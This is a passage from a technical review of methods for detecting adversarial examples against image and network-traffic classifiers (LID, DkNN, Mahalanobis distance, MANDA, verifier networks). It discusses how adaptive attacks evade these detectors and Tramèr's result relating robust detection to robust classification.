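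They also found that only 0.65% of the perturbations on CIFAR-10 moved the image closer to c, and took this as evidence that attacks push data away from the natural domain. Random noise would do the same, because in 3,072 dimensions a random step at least a tenth as long as the distance to c ends up farther from c more than 99% of the time. The theory therefore supports LID as a sign that a point is an outlier, whatever the cause. It doesn't explain why LID separates attacks from noise in the late layers of a network. That separation depends on the network magnifying one kind of change much more than the other.

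### Lower dimension in the gradients

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, report what looks like the opposite result, that adversarial inputs have a lower intrinsic dimension than natural ones. They measure it on gradients instead of activations. For each image, they calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters, usually only those in the last layer, would change the loss. This gives one long list of numbers per image, and a set of these lists from adversarial images had a lower dimension than a set from natural images.

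They suggest that adversarial images lie in narrow, steep parts of the loss surface, which forces their gradients into fewer directions. Ma and colleagues worked in a different space and measured how natural images are arranged around one adversarial image, whereas GradID's comparison of whole batches measures how adversarial gradients are arranged relative to one another.

Both results can hold even in a single space. Suppose natural data lie on a flat sheet and adversarial points lie along a straight line 3.4 units above it. The adversarial points have dimension 1 when measured among themselves, lower than the sheet's 2. But each has an LID of about 13 when measured against natural neighbours up to a distance of 4. This is another reason not to treat the LID of an adversarial example as the dimension of the region it lies in.

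To test a single image, GradID adds the image's gradient to a reference set of natural gradients and checks for an unusual change in the set's dimension. On CIFAR-10, it detected 92.7% to 100% of attacks, depending on which of five kinds was used. On photographs from COCO, it detected 85.4% to 95.3%. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on attackers who do not adapt to the detector.

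The method as described has a more basic problem, because it calculates the gradient of the loss for the image's true label. A defender doesn't know the true label of a new image, and one who did could detect an attack by comparing that label with the classifier's prediction. For the last layer, the gradient is the image's features multiplied by the error in the class probabilities. That error is about a hundred times larger when the classifier gives 99% probability to a wrong class for an adversarial image than when it gives 99% to the correct class for a natural one. If the method used the predicted label instead, the two errors would be equally small, and much of the difference between the gradients could disappear.

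The detection rates also come with many false alarms. GradID accepts an image only if its score falls between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean images, so it should flag about one in five clean images. Where attacks are rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

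## Class labels that disagree with nearby data

The fourth property Ma and colleagues give is that adversarial regions "have class distributions that differ from that of their closest data submanifold". Natural data almost never fall in such a region, so the only labels there are the ones the classifier assigns. The property therefore means that the classifier gives points in the region a different class from that of the nearest natural data. Local intrinsic dimensionality does not measure this, because it depends on the distances to an input's neighbours and not on their classes.

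### Nearest in what sense?

In pixel space, an adversarial example almost by definition has a predicted label that disagrees with nearby data. Suppose an attacker moves a natural image x of a cat by a distance of at most ε to x′, which the classifier labels "dog". If every natural image of another class is more than 2ε from x, then every one of them is more than ε from x′. Since x is within ε of x′, the nearest natural image to x′ must show a cat rather than a dog.

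A detector doesn't have the original image, so it can't use this argument directly and has to infer the true class from training images. This makes it a second classifier. If it always inferred the class correctly, the first classifier would be unnecessary. It helps only if it is accurate on natural images and doesn't make the same mistakes as the first classifier under attack.

An attacker can do little to change an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space, but those neighbours are not a very good guide to its class. An attack of size ε changes each distance by at most ε, so it can't reverse the order of two neighbours whose distances differ by more than 2ε. Optimised attacks are tiny compared with the distances between photographs, so an attacked photograph of a cat keeps nearly the same neighbours. But photographs with similar pixels may share only a background, so many of those neighbours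 may not be cats. The late layers of a network group images by class much better, but an attack that changes the predicted label also moves the image's representation in those layers.

Ma and colleagues argue that an image whose neighbours come mostly from the original data surface is probably not adversarial. That is plausible in a late layer. In pixel space it is backwards, because under the fourth property an attacked image of a cat would have ordinary cat images as its neighbours, even though the classifier labels it as something else.

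### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared an input with the training data at every layer. Their method, DkNN, works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and store each layer's activations.
2. For a new image x, find the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer.
3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
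4. Compare the count with those of a calibration set, which consists of natural images with known labels that the network did not train on.

The last step gives each label a score:

pⱼ(x) = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j)

DkNN predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. A credibility of 0.02 means that only 2% of the calibration images had as little support from their neighbours.

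DkNN was about as accurate as the network on natural images, scoring 99.1% to the network's 99.2% on MNIST and 90.9% to its 90.6% on SVHN. The table gives the accuracy of both under attack, including on traffic-sign photographs.

| Attack | MNIST, network | MNIST, DkNN | SVHN, network | SVHN, DkNN | Signs, network | Signs, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 27.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% | 28.6% | 12.3% | 22.3% |
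| Basic iterative method | 0.7% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 17.9% | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, κ = 0 | 0.7% | 94.4% | 4.7% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 74.5% |

At its lowest confidence setting, Carlini and Wagner's attack leaves most of an image's neighbours in the original class, so DkNN often recovers the true label. On SVHN, DkNN classified 80.5% of these adversarial images correctly, while the network classified 4.7% correctly. DkNN was therefore right and the network wrong on at least 75.8% of them, and comparing the two labels would detect all of those. For the basic iterative method, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 13.2%.

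To catch the rest, the detector has to use credibility. Papernot and McDaniel report that most attacked traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5. But a threshold of 0.5 could also flag up to half of natural images from the same source as the calibration set, because the score is a rank among natural images. A threshold of 0.05 would limit these false positives to about 5%, but we can't infer from the reported result how many attacks fall below 0.05.

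### One cat, four layers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the disagreement disappears as an image passes through a network. The network has four layers, and the detector finds 75 neighbours at each. The first image is an ordinary photograph of a cat. The second shows a cat on a lawn, although most training photographs taken on lawns show dogs. The third is an attacked copy of the first, and the network labels this copy "dog".

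| Layer | Ordinary cat: cats among neighbours | Cat on a lawn: cats | Attacked cat: cats | Attacked cat: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55 | 15 | 54 | 8 |
| Second | 62 | 30 | 48 | 15 |
| Third | 70 | 60 | 20 | 48 |
| Last | 75 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Total of 300 | 262 | 180 | 122 | 146 |

At the last layer, all 75 neighbours of the attacked cat are dogs, which matches the network's prediction. A detector that used only this layer would rate the attack as highly as the ordinary cat. At the first layer, only 8 neighbours are dogs, so the attack is obvious. But only 15 neighbours of the cat on the lawn are cats at that layer, so a strict threshold there would reject that image too.

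Summed over the layers, the nonconformity is 38 for the ordinary cat, 120 for the cat on the lawn and 154 for the attacked cat with the label "dog". A threshold between 120 and 154 would separate the last two, but the margin is thin. An attack that put 34 more dogs among the cat's neighbors at the first three layers would lower its score to 120, the same as that of the cat on the lawn.

Real networks show a similar pattern. On traffic signs, Papernot and McDaniel found that attacked images' neighbours in the early layers had more varied labels than those of clean images. They also tried to fool DkNN by making an image's first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class. This succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits and 70.0% of SVHN images, but the altered SVHN images they printed were either ambiguous to a person or showed the other class's digit. Early layers are therefore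 harder to manipulate without changing what the image shows, at least on digits.

Early layers also require a lot of storage and computation. In Papernot and McDaniel's networks, they had tens of thousands of activations. The defender must store these for every training image and search through them for every new image. DkNN uses an approximate search to make this practical.

If a defender can check only one layer, a sensible choice is the earliest one where the neighbours classify natural images almost as accurately as the network does. Earlier layers produce more false positives, while at later layers the attack has had more of the network in which to change the input's neighbours. Using several layers is safer, but the defender must then choose how to weight them. DkNN weights them equally. Training the weights on known attacks can work better, but it fits the detector to those attacks.

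### Gaussian classes and Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the stored neighbours with a simple summary of each class. Let f(x) be an image's features at some layer, and μ_c the average features of the training images of class c. The covariance matrix Σ records how features vary around their own class average, pooled over all classes. The score is

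M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Without the minus sign, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. If the features are uncorrelated, it divides each squared difference by that feature's variance. A difference of 3 contributes 36 if the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but 2.25 if it is 2.

Lee and colleagues justify the formula through the softmax, the standard output layer that turns a network's scores into probabilities. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the term f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x) in the expanded squared distance is the same for every class and cancels when one compares classes. What remains is linear in f(x), like the scores in a softmax layer, so Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier. The reverse doesn't follow, since a softmax layer can work well on features that aren't Gaussian, but Lee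 and colleagues found that choosing the class with the nearest average was about as accurate as the network itself.

A softmax layer uses only the differences between class scores, so it can give 99% probability to "dog" for an image whose features are far from every class average. The Mahalanobis score for that image would be very low, because it includes the term that cancels in the softmax.

Strictly speaking, this detector doesn't test the fourth property, because it uses the closest class instead of the class the classifier chose. Suppose that at an early layer an attacked cat has a squared distance of 10 from the cat average and 60 from the dog average, and the classifier labels it "dog". The 60 would reveal the conflict, but the formula uses the 10, so the image passes as an ordinary cat. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which includes the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline,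 accordingly explains the detector by saying that attacks tend to leave the data manifold. Feinman and colleagues' kernel density, by contrast, does use the classifier's label.

Lee and colleagues computed the score at several layers and trained a logistic regression to weight them. Before scoring, they also nudged each image slightly in the direction that raised its score, which in their tests on unfamiliar images helped to separate normal from abnormal inputs. These are the AUCs for a ResNet, a common type of deep network, on CIFAR-10:

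| Attack | Density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 81.21% | 99.69% | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Basic iterative method | 82.28% | 96.28% | 99.57% | 98.91% |
| DeepFool | 81.07% | 88.51% | 91.57% | 78.06% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 55.93% | 82.23% | 95.84% | 93.90% |

The paper's introduction gives the 95.8% as the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate, but the results table lists it as an AUC, which is a weaker claim. Mahalanobis distance still beat LID in nearly every test. LID scored 82.23% against Carlini and Wagner's attack in this paper, far below the 98.94% that Ma and colleagues measured on their own CIFAR-10 network, so a detector's ranking may depend heavily on the classifier it protects.

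*Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Mahalanobis detector's AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 was 97.36% on a ResNet but only 62.16% on ShuffleNet, a smaller network. On ImageNet it was 64.97%. Mao and colleagues trained their own detector on the distances and class labels of an image's 50 nearest neighbours. Its AUC was higher on ShuffleNet, at 82.89%, but no better on ImageNet, at 63.79%. They attribute the ImageNet result to the large number of classes, which makes the neighbours' labels confusing. Their detector also never receives the classifier's label for the image, so it can learn that the neighbours' labels are mixed or change between layers, but not whether they disagree with the classifier.

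Recent comparisons are mostly unfavourable to Mahalanobis detection:

- *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested it on three networks for medical images. It was less accurate than the paper's own noise-based method on all three, with more false positives.
- *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) applied it to networks that distinguish real photographs from deepfakes. On one of them, the AUC for separating attacks from all other inputs was 51.5%. Real photographs that had merely gone through JPEG compression were farther from the average real photograph than the attacked images were.
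- According to *AEGIS* (2026), both Mahalanobis and LID detectors often get worse on deeper networks and more complex data.

Mahalanobis detection also collapses when the attacker includes the distance in the attack, as *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found.

One possible fix is to give each class its own covariance. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 along some feature and another, equally common class has a variance of 9, so the pooled variance is 5. With the pooled variance, an attacked image 4 units from the first class's average has a squared distance of 16/5 = 3.2, while a natural image 6 units from the second class's average has 36/5 = 7.2, so the detector would flag the natural image first. With separate variances, the squared distances are 16/1 = 16 and 36/9 = 4, so it would flag the attacked image first.

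Estimating a separate covariance for each class takes much more data than estimating a shared one. For 512 features, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. To address this, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* reduces the number of features and splits each covariance into a shared part and a class-specific part.

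### Generative classifiers

Lee and colleagues' Gaussian model is a simple generative classifier. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier instead learns how likely the image is under each class, p(x | y), and chooses the class that maximises

log p(x | y) + log p(y)

A defender can use this to detect adversarial images by flagging those that are unlikely under every class, or those that the generative classifier and the main network label differently. The second check tests the fourth property directly.

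The check is worthwhile only if the two classifiers are independent. A Gaussian classifier on a network's last hidden layer uses the same features as the network's output, so an attack that moves a cat image's features to the middle of the dog features will make both classifiers label it a dog. A generative classifier trained on pixels is more independent but harder to make accurate. At the 3.464 bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues measured, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,600 bits to describe, and nearly all of them describe texture and background. Odds of 99 to 1 between "cat" and "dog" are a difference of only 6.6 bits, so an error of less than 0.1% in the log-likelihood can change the label. Lee and colleagues note that generative classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than ordinary ones, and this sensitivity to small errors may be why.

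### MANDA

*MANDA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that looks for inputs whose class label disagrees with nearby data. It protects systems that classify network traffic as benign or malicious. An attacker might lengthen a connection slightly so that the system labels an intrusion "benign", but the altered traffic must still work as an intrusion. Wang and colleagues reason that it will therefore stay close to other malicious traffic.

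MANDA's second opinion comes from a manifold model that spreads known labels to nearby points and along clusters of data. If p is the manifold model's list of class probabilities and q is the classifier's, the conflict score is

‖p‖ + ‖q‖ − ‖p + q‖

The score is zero when the two lists are identical. If one model assigns probability 1 to "malicious" and the other assigns probability 1 to "benign", the score is 1 + 1 − √2 ≈ 0.59. It is only about 0.13 if the manifold model assigns 0.5 to each class and the classifier assigns 1 to either. This last case arises where benign and malicious traffic overlap. To cover it, MANDA also tests whether small random noise changes the classifier's output.

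The table shows the share of attacks detected at a 5% false-positive rate on NSL-KDD, a standard set of traffic records. The attacks could change only some features, each by at most 5% of its range.

| Attack | Conflict score alone | Noise test alone | MANDA (both) | Kernel density and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 94.04% | 17.27% | 92.88% | 12.60% |
| Basic iterative method | 98.41% | 27.91% | 98.04% | 14.78% |
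| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98.38% | 71.00% | 95.93% | 28.07% |

The conflict score accounts for nearly all of the detection, and adding the noise test slightly lowers the detection rate at this threshold. The 98.41% in the paper's abstract also comes from the conflict score alone, not the full system.

A more confident attack makes the conflict larger, which gives the conflict score an advantage over LID and noise tests. When Wang and colleagues raised the attack's confidence margin from 10% to 80%, the noise test's AUC fell from 93.20% to 89.50%, while the conflict score's rose slightly, from 96.49% to 96.86%. However, these attacks were not designed to fool the manifold model.

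The strong results are probably due largely to the data. Traffic records have meaningful features, such as the duration of a connection, and the attacks left the protocol and other essential features unchanged, so a record's nearest neighbours were a reliable indication of its true class. On MNIST, MANDA detected 89% to 99% of attacks at the same false-positive rate, using 64 features from an autoencoder. Digits are also unusually easy for nearest-neighbour methods, so this result is weak evidence that MANDA would work on photographs.

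### Natural inputs that also disagree

Some natural inputs also conflict with their neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel found several by searching for test images where DkNN assigned a different label from the recorded one with high credibility. Some were mislabelled, such as an MNIST 4 labelled 9. Others were ambiguous, such as a digit that looks like a 5 its writer had corrected to a 0. An ambiguous digit can have neighbours from both classes at every layer, so a detector may flag it whichever label the classifier assigns.

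If a detector uses only the nearest neighbour, each mislabelled training image can cause false alarms for inputs close to it. With 75 neighbours, one wrong label has little effect. For Gaussian classes, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* estimates each class's average and covariance from the most tightly grouped subset of its images. If the subset is three-quarters of the class, bad data in almost a quarter of the images can't push the estimates arbitrarily far, but the estimates may still be inaccurate. Using a subset can also exclude unusual but genuine members of the class.

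Rare members of a class are the hardest natural inputs to handle. If the training set contains only 20 hairless cats, at least 55 of a new hairless cat's 75 neighbours must be something else, and in the early layers many may not be cats. Using fewer neighbours would help the hairless cats but make every mislabelled image matter more. Mao and colleagues illustrate the same weakness in LID and Mahalanobis distance with a drawing. In it, both methods flag a natural outlier and miss an attacked image that lies among the data. Unusual viewpoints have a similar effect. MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees had an average DkNN credibility of 9%, not much above the 6% for letters of the alphabet.

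An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate in a small subgroup. If a detector flags 1% of ordinary inputs and 81% of a subgroup that makes up a twentieth of the data, its overall rate is 5%.

Disagreement also occurs when the classifier is wrong. Wang and colleagues' classifier was 90.64% accurate on clean NSL-KDD traffic, so a second method that was always right would have disagreed with it on 9.36% of clean records. Those alarms count as false positives in a test, although a security team would want to see them. But at a 5% false-positive rate, nearly all alarms would still be false wherever attacks are rare.

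## When the attacker knows the detector

A trait shared by every known attack is of limited use to a defender if attackers can easily remove it. An attacker who knows how a detector works can search for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector scores as normal. This search is similar to an ordinary attack, with one more requirement.

The classifier makes errors in many directions around a natural photograph. The detector has to accept nearly all natural images, and it should accept slightly noisy ones too, so the set of images it accepts is large. If that set includes a misclassified image within the perturbation budget, an attacker can evade the detector. Evading the detector may require a larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone.

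### The cost of evading ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors in their 2017 study. By their count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table shows how far their attack had to move an image on average, without and with a detector to evade. The last column shows how much each value in the image would change if the longer distance were spread evenly over all of them.

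| Detector | Distance, no detector | Distance when evading it | Change per value, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network that examines the image, MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 21 |
| Second network that examines an inner layer, CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1 |
| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 34 |
| Dropout uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Kernel density, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 35 |

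On MNIST, evading kernel density detection required the largest changes to the image. The average distance from the original was 3.81, at which people begin to notice that the digit has been tampered with. On CIFAR-10 the detector didn't help, because the adversarial images usually already had a higher density than the originals.

Dropout fits Carlini and Wagner's tally poorly. They call it the only one of the ten detectors they did not completely break, and evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times the usual distance, a larger proportional increase than on MNIST. But a change of five brightness levels is still invisible, so their tally seems to depend partly on whether a person could see the difference. The extra distance is probably needed because an image has to fool the network whichever units dropout switches off. That is nearly as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never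 seen, which takes about four times the usual distance on CIFAR-10.

The first adaptive attack tried on the dropout detector failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images. A better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector would have seemed fairly robust if testing had stopped after the first attempt, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is secure.

Keeping the detector's details secret doesn't help much either. The attack on kernel density worked just as well at the same distance when the attacker estimated density from a twentieth of the training data that the defender had not used. Images that evaded the dropout detector on one MNIST network also worked 90% of the time against another network trained on different data. Increasing the average distance to 4.23 raised the success rate to 98%.

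### By-products and conditions of success

Carlini and Wagner conclude in their abstract that the properties people believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. In their closing section, they say only that no intrinsic property is known so far. The second claim is better because a detector's score only estimates a property. They found adversarial images with normal scores for all ten detectors, and one such image is enough to refute the claim that all adversarial images have abnormal scores on a given detector. But an image with a normal kernel density in the last hidden layer can still lie off the data manifold, and almost certainly does, since nearly any change to the pixels moves it off.

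Adversarial images have at least one intrinsic property, since by definition the classifier mislabels them, but a detector can't check for this because it doesn't know the right label.

A trait of adversarial images is a by-product of the attack if other images within the same perturbation budget fool the classifier without it, and a condition of success if every image that fools the classifier within that budget has it. The bright border pixels that revealed attacks on MNIST were a by-product. The high local intrinsic dimensionality of low-confidence attacks was also a by-product on at least some networks.

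Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that many by-products of adversarial attacks come from the attack's objective. An attack that minimizes the change to an image leaves it unusually close to the decision boundary, while one that maximizes the loss leaves the classifier unusually confident. Both traits are easy to detect, but an attack can cause a misclassification without producing either. They call it a common misconception that such traits can reveal all adversarial examples.

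Whether low density is a by-product of an attack or a condition of its success can depend on how much the attacker may change the image. Suppose that people would reject any MNIST digit changed by more than 3. An attacker who had to change a digit by 3.81 to evade the kernel density detector would then fail, so low density would work like a condition of success. With a limit of 4, the attacker could evade the detector, and low density would be a by-product. Even at the lower limit, the conclusion would hold only for the best attack tried so far, since a better one might evade the detector with a smaller change.

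### The later record

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen published defences, including some detectors, and circumvented them all. Nearly all the designers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks.

One of the thirteen relied on its designers' explicit claim that an adversarial image could not easily imitate two traits of natural images at once. Natural images usually keep their label under random noise, but a small adversarial change can flip it. Adversarial images could imitate both traits, probably because an image can be close to a decision boundary yet far enough past it that random noise almost never moves it back across.

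A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, evaded four more detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants weaknesses in the classifier during training and flags inputs that seem to exploit them.
- Dense layer analysis trains a second network to recognise unusual activations.
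- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that works on a transformed copy of the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relationships between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images.

The table gives the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen label and passed the detector. The false-positive rate is 5% unless the column gives a different one.

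| Detector | Original evaluation | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 0.031 | Budget 0.031, half of natural images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% | 100% | 62% |

The last column shows that even a threshold strict enough to reject half of all natural images would have let most of the attacks through. The steganalysis result needs some caution because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector themselves, using the simpler of its two feature sets and a different final classifier. They also found it hard to push the adversarial images' scores below those of the originals, so this detector's AUC stayed close to 50%, while the other detectors did worse than chance.

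The honeypot result is a clear example of a by-product, because the defender created the trait on purpose. Ordinary attacks tended to exploit the planted weaknesses because those were the easiest to find, but the classifier had plenty of others.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the history of adversarial defences as a "persistent cycle" of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. According to the paper, only certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, and adversarial training have survived, and both have serious limitations.

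### Mahalanobis detection under adaptive attack

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, by Ali Borji, describes images that, unlike ordinary adversarial images, have changed so much that people can't recognise them, yet the classifier still labels them correctly. One example is a picture of a frog that the classifier still labels "frog". In a pilot with five people, human recognition fell from 85% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 9% at an L2 distance of 12, or about 55 brightness levels per value, while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 100%.

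With its threshold set for 5% false positives, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every image at this distance when the attacker ignored it, and none when the attacker took it into account. The classifier kept the original label for at least 99% of the images in the second case, and the size of the change stayed almost the same. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different data, also missed all of them. The attack began to fail only when it put far more effort into lowering the Mahalanobis distance than it needed to evade detection.

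This attacker can change the image without limit, unlike an ordinary one, so the result alone is weak evidence about small perturbations. But both attackers can fool the classifier and evade the detector with the same change. An image whose features are close to the average frog's will usually get the label "frog" as well. Because the Mahalanobis score uses whichever class is closest, an ordinary attacker can achieve both goals by moving a frog image's features into the middle of the ship class.

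*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) provides the missing test. Its attacks targeted each detector directly and changed each input value by at most 8/255. The detectors were a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features, a detector trained on activations, two scores computed from the classifier's output, and the paper's own detector, a second network called a verifier.

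| Detector | AUC, CIFAR-10 | Attacks accepted, CIFAR-10 | Attacks accepted, SVHN | Attacks accepted, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55% | 100% | 96.97% | 99.70% |
| Activations | 3.03% | 98.00% | 98.60% | 100% |
| Energy (combines all class scores) | 1.92% | 99.27% | 97.00% | 99.93% |
| Highest class probability | 2.72% | 99.37% | 97.17% | 99.90% |
| Verifier | 79.10% | 57.23% | 56.90% | 51.30% |

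Reversing the decision rule wouldn't fix the detectors with AUCs near zero, because an attacker who knew about the reversal could stop optimizing once the score reached the range of natural inputs.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true label of images designed to fool both networks. It flags an input when the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected 38.83% of the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, while the other detectors caught almost none.

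That resistance came from training on adaptive attacks. In a separate comparison, removing this training cut the verifier's AUC from 81.66% to 0.98%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also identified activation patterns that distinguish genuine members of a class from attacks, and used them to make harder training examples. Without these patterns, the AUC under attack was slightly higher, at 83.24%. The patterns did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, but it was still only 85.70% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.43% for the classifier.

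The verifier accepted 95.63% of attacks limited by L2 distance on CIFAR-10 and 94.53% on SVHN, but only 37.60% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a weakness across types of perturbation, but the size of the attacks may matter as much. Their L2 limit was 3.0 on every dataset. Changing every value of a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of only 1.74, so the L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN could be much larger than anything in training. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 by 96 pixels. At that size the same change has an L2 length of 5.2, so the L2 limit was the stricter one.

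### A case where the attacker seemed to need the property

Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, argue that their detector measures something an attacker needs. They study robot software that predicts a short stretch of the future before acting. A planner may choose the action with the best predicted outcome, so an attacker can mislead it by slightly altering the camera image to spoil the prediction. The detector measures how strongly the prediction model's own denoiser would still correct the predicted frames. Against attackers unaware of the detector, its AUC was 89% at a budget of 0.1 and 100% at 0.2 and 0.4.

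They argue that realistic futures lie on a manifold. Almost any push off the manifold spoils a prediction, but steering it to a particular realistic future is hard because the prediction has to land back on the manifold in the right place. An attacker who stays on the manifold to avoid detection would therefore have to give up damaging the prediction.

They tested this with an attacker who put increasing effort into evasion. They measured damage as one minus the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean predictions, so zero means no change.

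| Effort put into evasion | Damage | Share of the original damage | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.279 | 100% | 100% |
| Light | 0.241 | 86% | 88% |
| Medium | 0.156 | 56% | 31% |
| Heavy | 0.064 | 23% | 6% |

Chen and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that the defence holds. With medium effort, the attacked predictions looked more normal than clean ones, and more than half of the damage remained. An attacker who only wanted to reduce the detector to chance could presumably keep more of the damage. In another of their experiments, random noise at a budget of 0.2 caused damage of only 0.013, so the damage that survives evasion is far from trivial.

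The adaptive test covered four simulated tasks and measured only the predictions, so it is unclear whether the remaining damage would make a robot fail. On a different robot system with no detector, an attack on the camera image cut a planner's success rate from 55% to 5% in 20 trials of one task. In a robot that kept correcting itself from new camera images, spoiled predictions lowered the success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%.

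Damage here means any departure from the clean prediction, so a realistic but wrong future would count as damage without leaving the manifold. Whether a damaging attack must leave the manifold therefore depends on how hard it is to steer the prediction toward a chosen target. The attack closed only about 21% of the gap when the target was a different scene, and the predicted frames still showed the original scene. It closed 45% to 52% when the target was the same scene with a different instruction, and it fooled a verifier in all five tests. An attacker who wants the robot to do the wrong thing in the same scene may never need to leave the manifold.

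The attacker still faces a trade-off here that most of the image detectors don't impose. Causing the greatest damage appears to require leaving the manifold, though some damage is possible without leaving it. Something similar may happen with adversarial patches, conspicuous printed patterns that make a system miss an object. *SpaNN* (2025), which presents a patch detector, found that another detector's success depended on how effective the patch was. If a patch evades such a detector by being less effective, the defender still faces less harm.

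### What detection is still worth

Detectors remain useful against attackers who don't know about them, though the protection varies with the network. Borji's adaptive attack reduced the Mahalanobis detector's detection rate to 0%, but the same detector caught 98% of ordinary adversarial images when the attacker was unaware of it. On a small vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, it caught only 43% to 50% of Borji's large-change images even without an adaptive attack.

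A defender also can't assume that a detector will catch attacks designed to evade a different one. In *SpaNN*, patches optimised to evade the paper's own detector also evaded the other detectors in the comparison.

A detector can still make attacks harder when the attacker adapts to it. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that examines sequences of queries to a classifier, since an attacker without access to the network has to try many similar images. An adaptive attack still succeeded, but only by adding substantial noise. The paper argues that any attack that evades the detector would need similarly large changes, but a single attack can't establish that.

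More noise is a problem for the attacker if a person will look at the image, but it matters much less if nobody will, as when software processes uploads automatically. The fivefold increase for dropout on CIFAR-10 wouldn't help even a human reviewer, because the altered images still look the same as the originals.

The value of partial detection also depends on what happens after an alarm. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier accepts 57% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. If outcomes are independent, an attacker who can try three images at no risk will get at least one through 92% of the time. If the first alarm closes the attacker's account, the chance of getting five attacks through is only about 6%.

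## Robust detection and robust classification

Adaptive attacks have defeated most detectors one at a time, but these individual failures do not rule out a better design. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a general reason to expect that a robust detector will be difficult to build. It shows how to turn a detector that stops every attack up to a distance ε into a classifier that is correct under every attack up to ε/2. The classifier would take far too long to run, but it needs no more training data than the detector.

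### What the theorem counts as a failure

Let f be a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means that it rejects the input. For natural inputs x with true label y, the robust risk with detection is the share on which f fails:

R(f) = E[ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. So f fails on x if it mislabels or rejects x itself, or if it mislabels any input within ε of x. A detector that rejects everything has a risk of 100%, because rejecting a natural input counts as an error. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus the risk.

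Under this definition, f can reject a faintly noisy copy of x without making an error, because the copy is one of the inputs x̂, though a user might well call that a false alarm.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr's classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search every input within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
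3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

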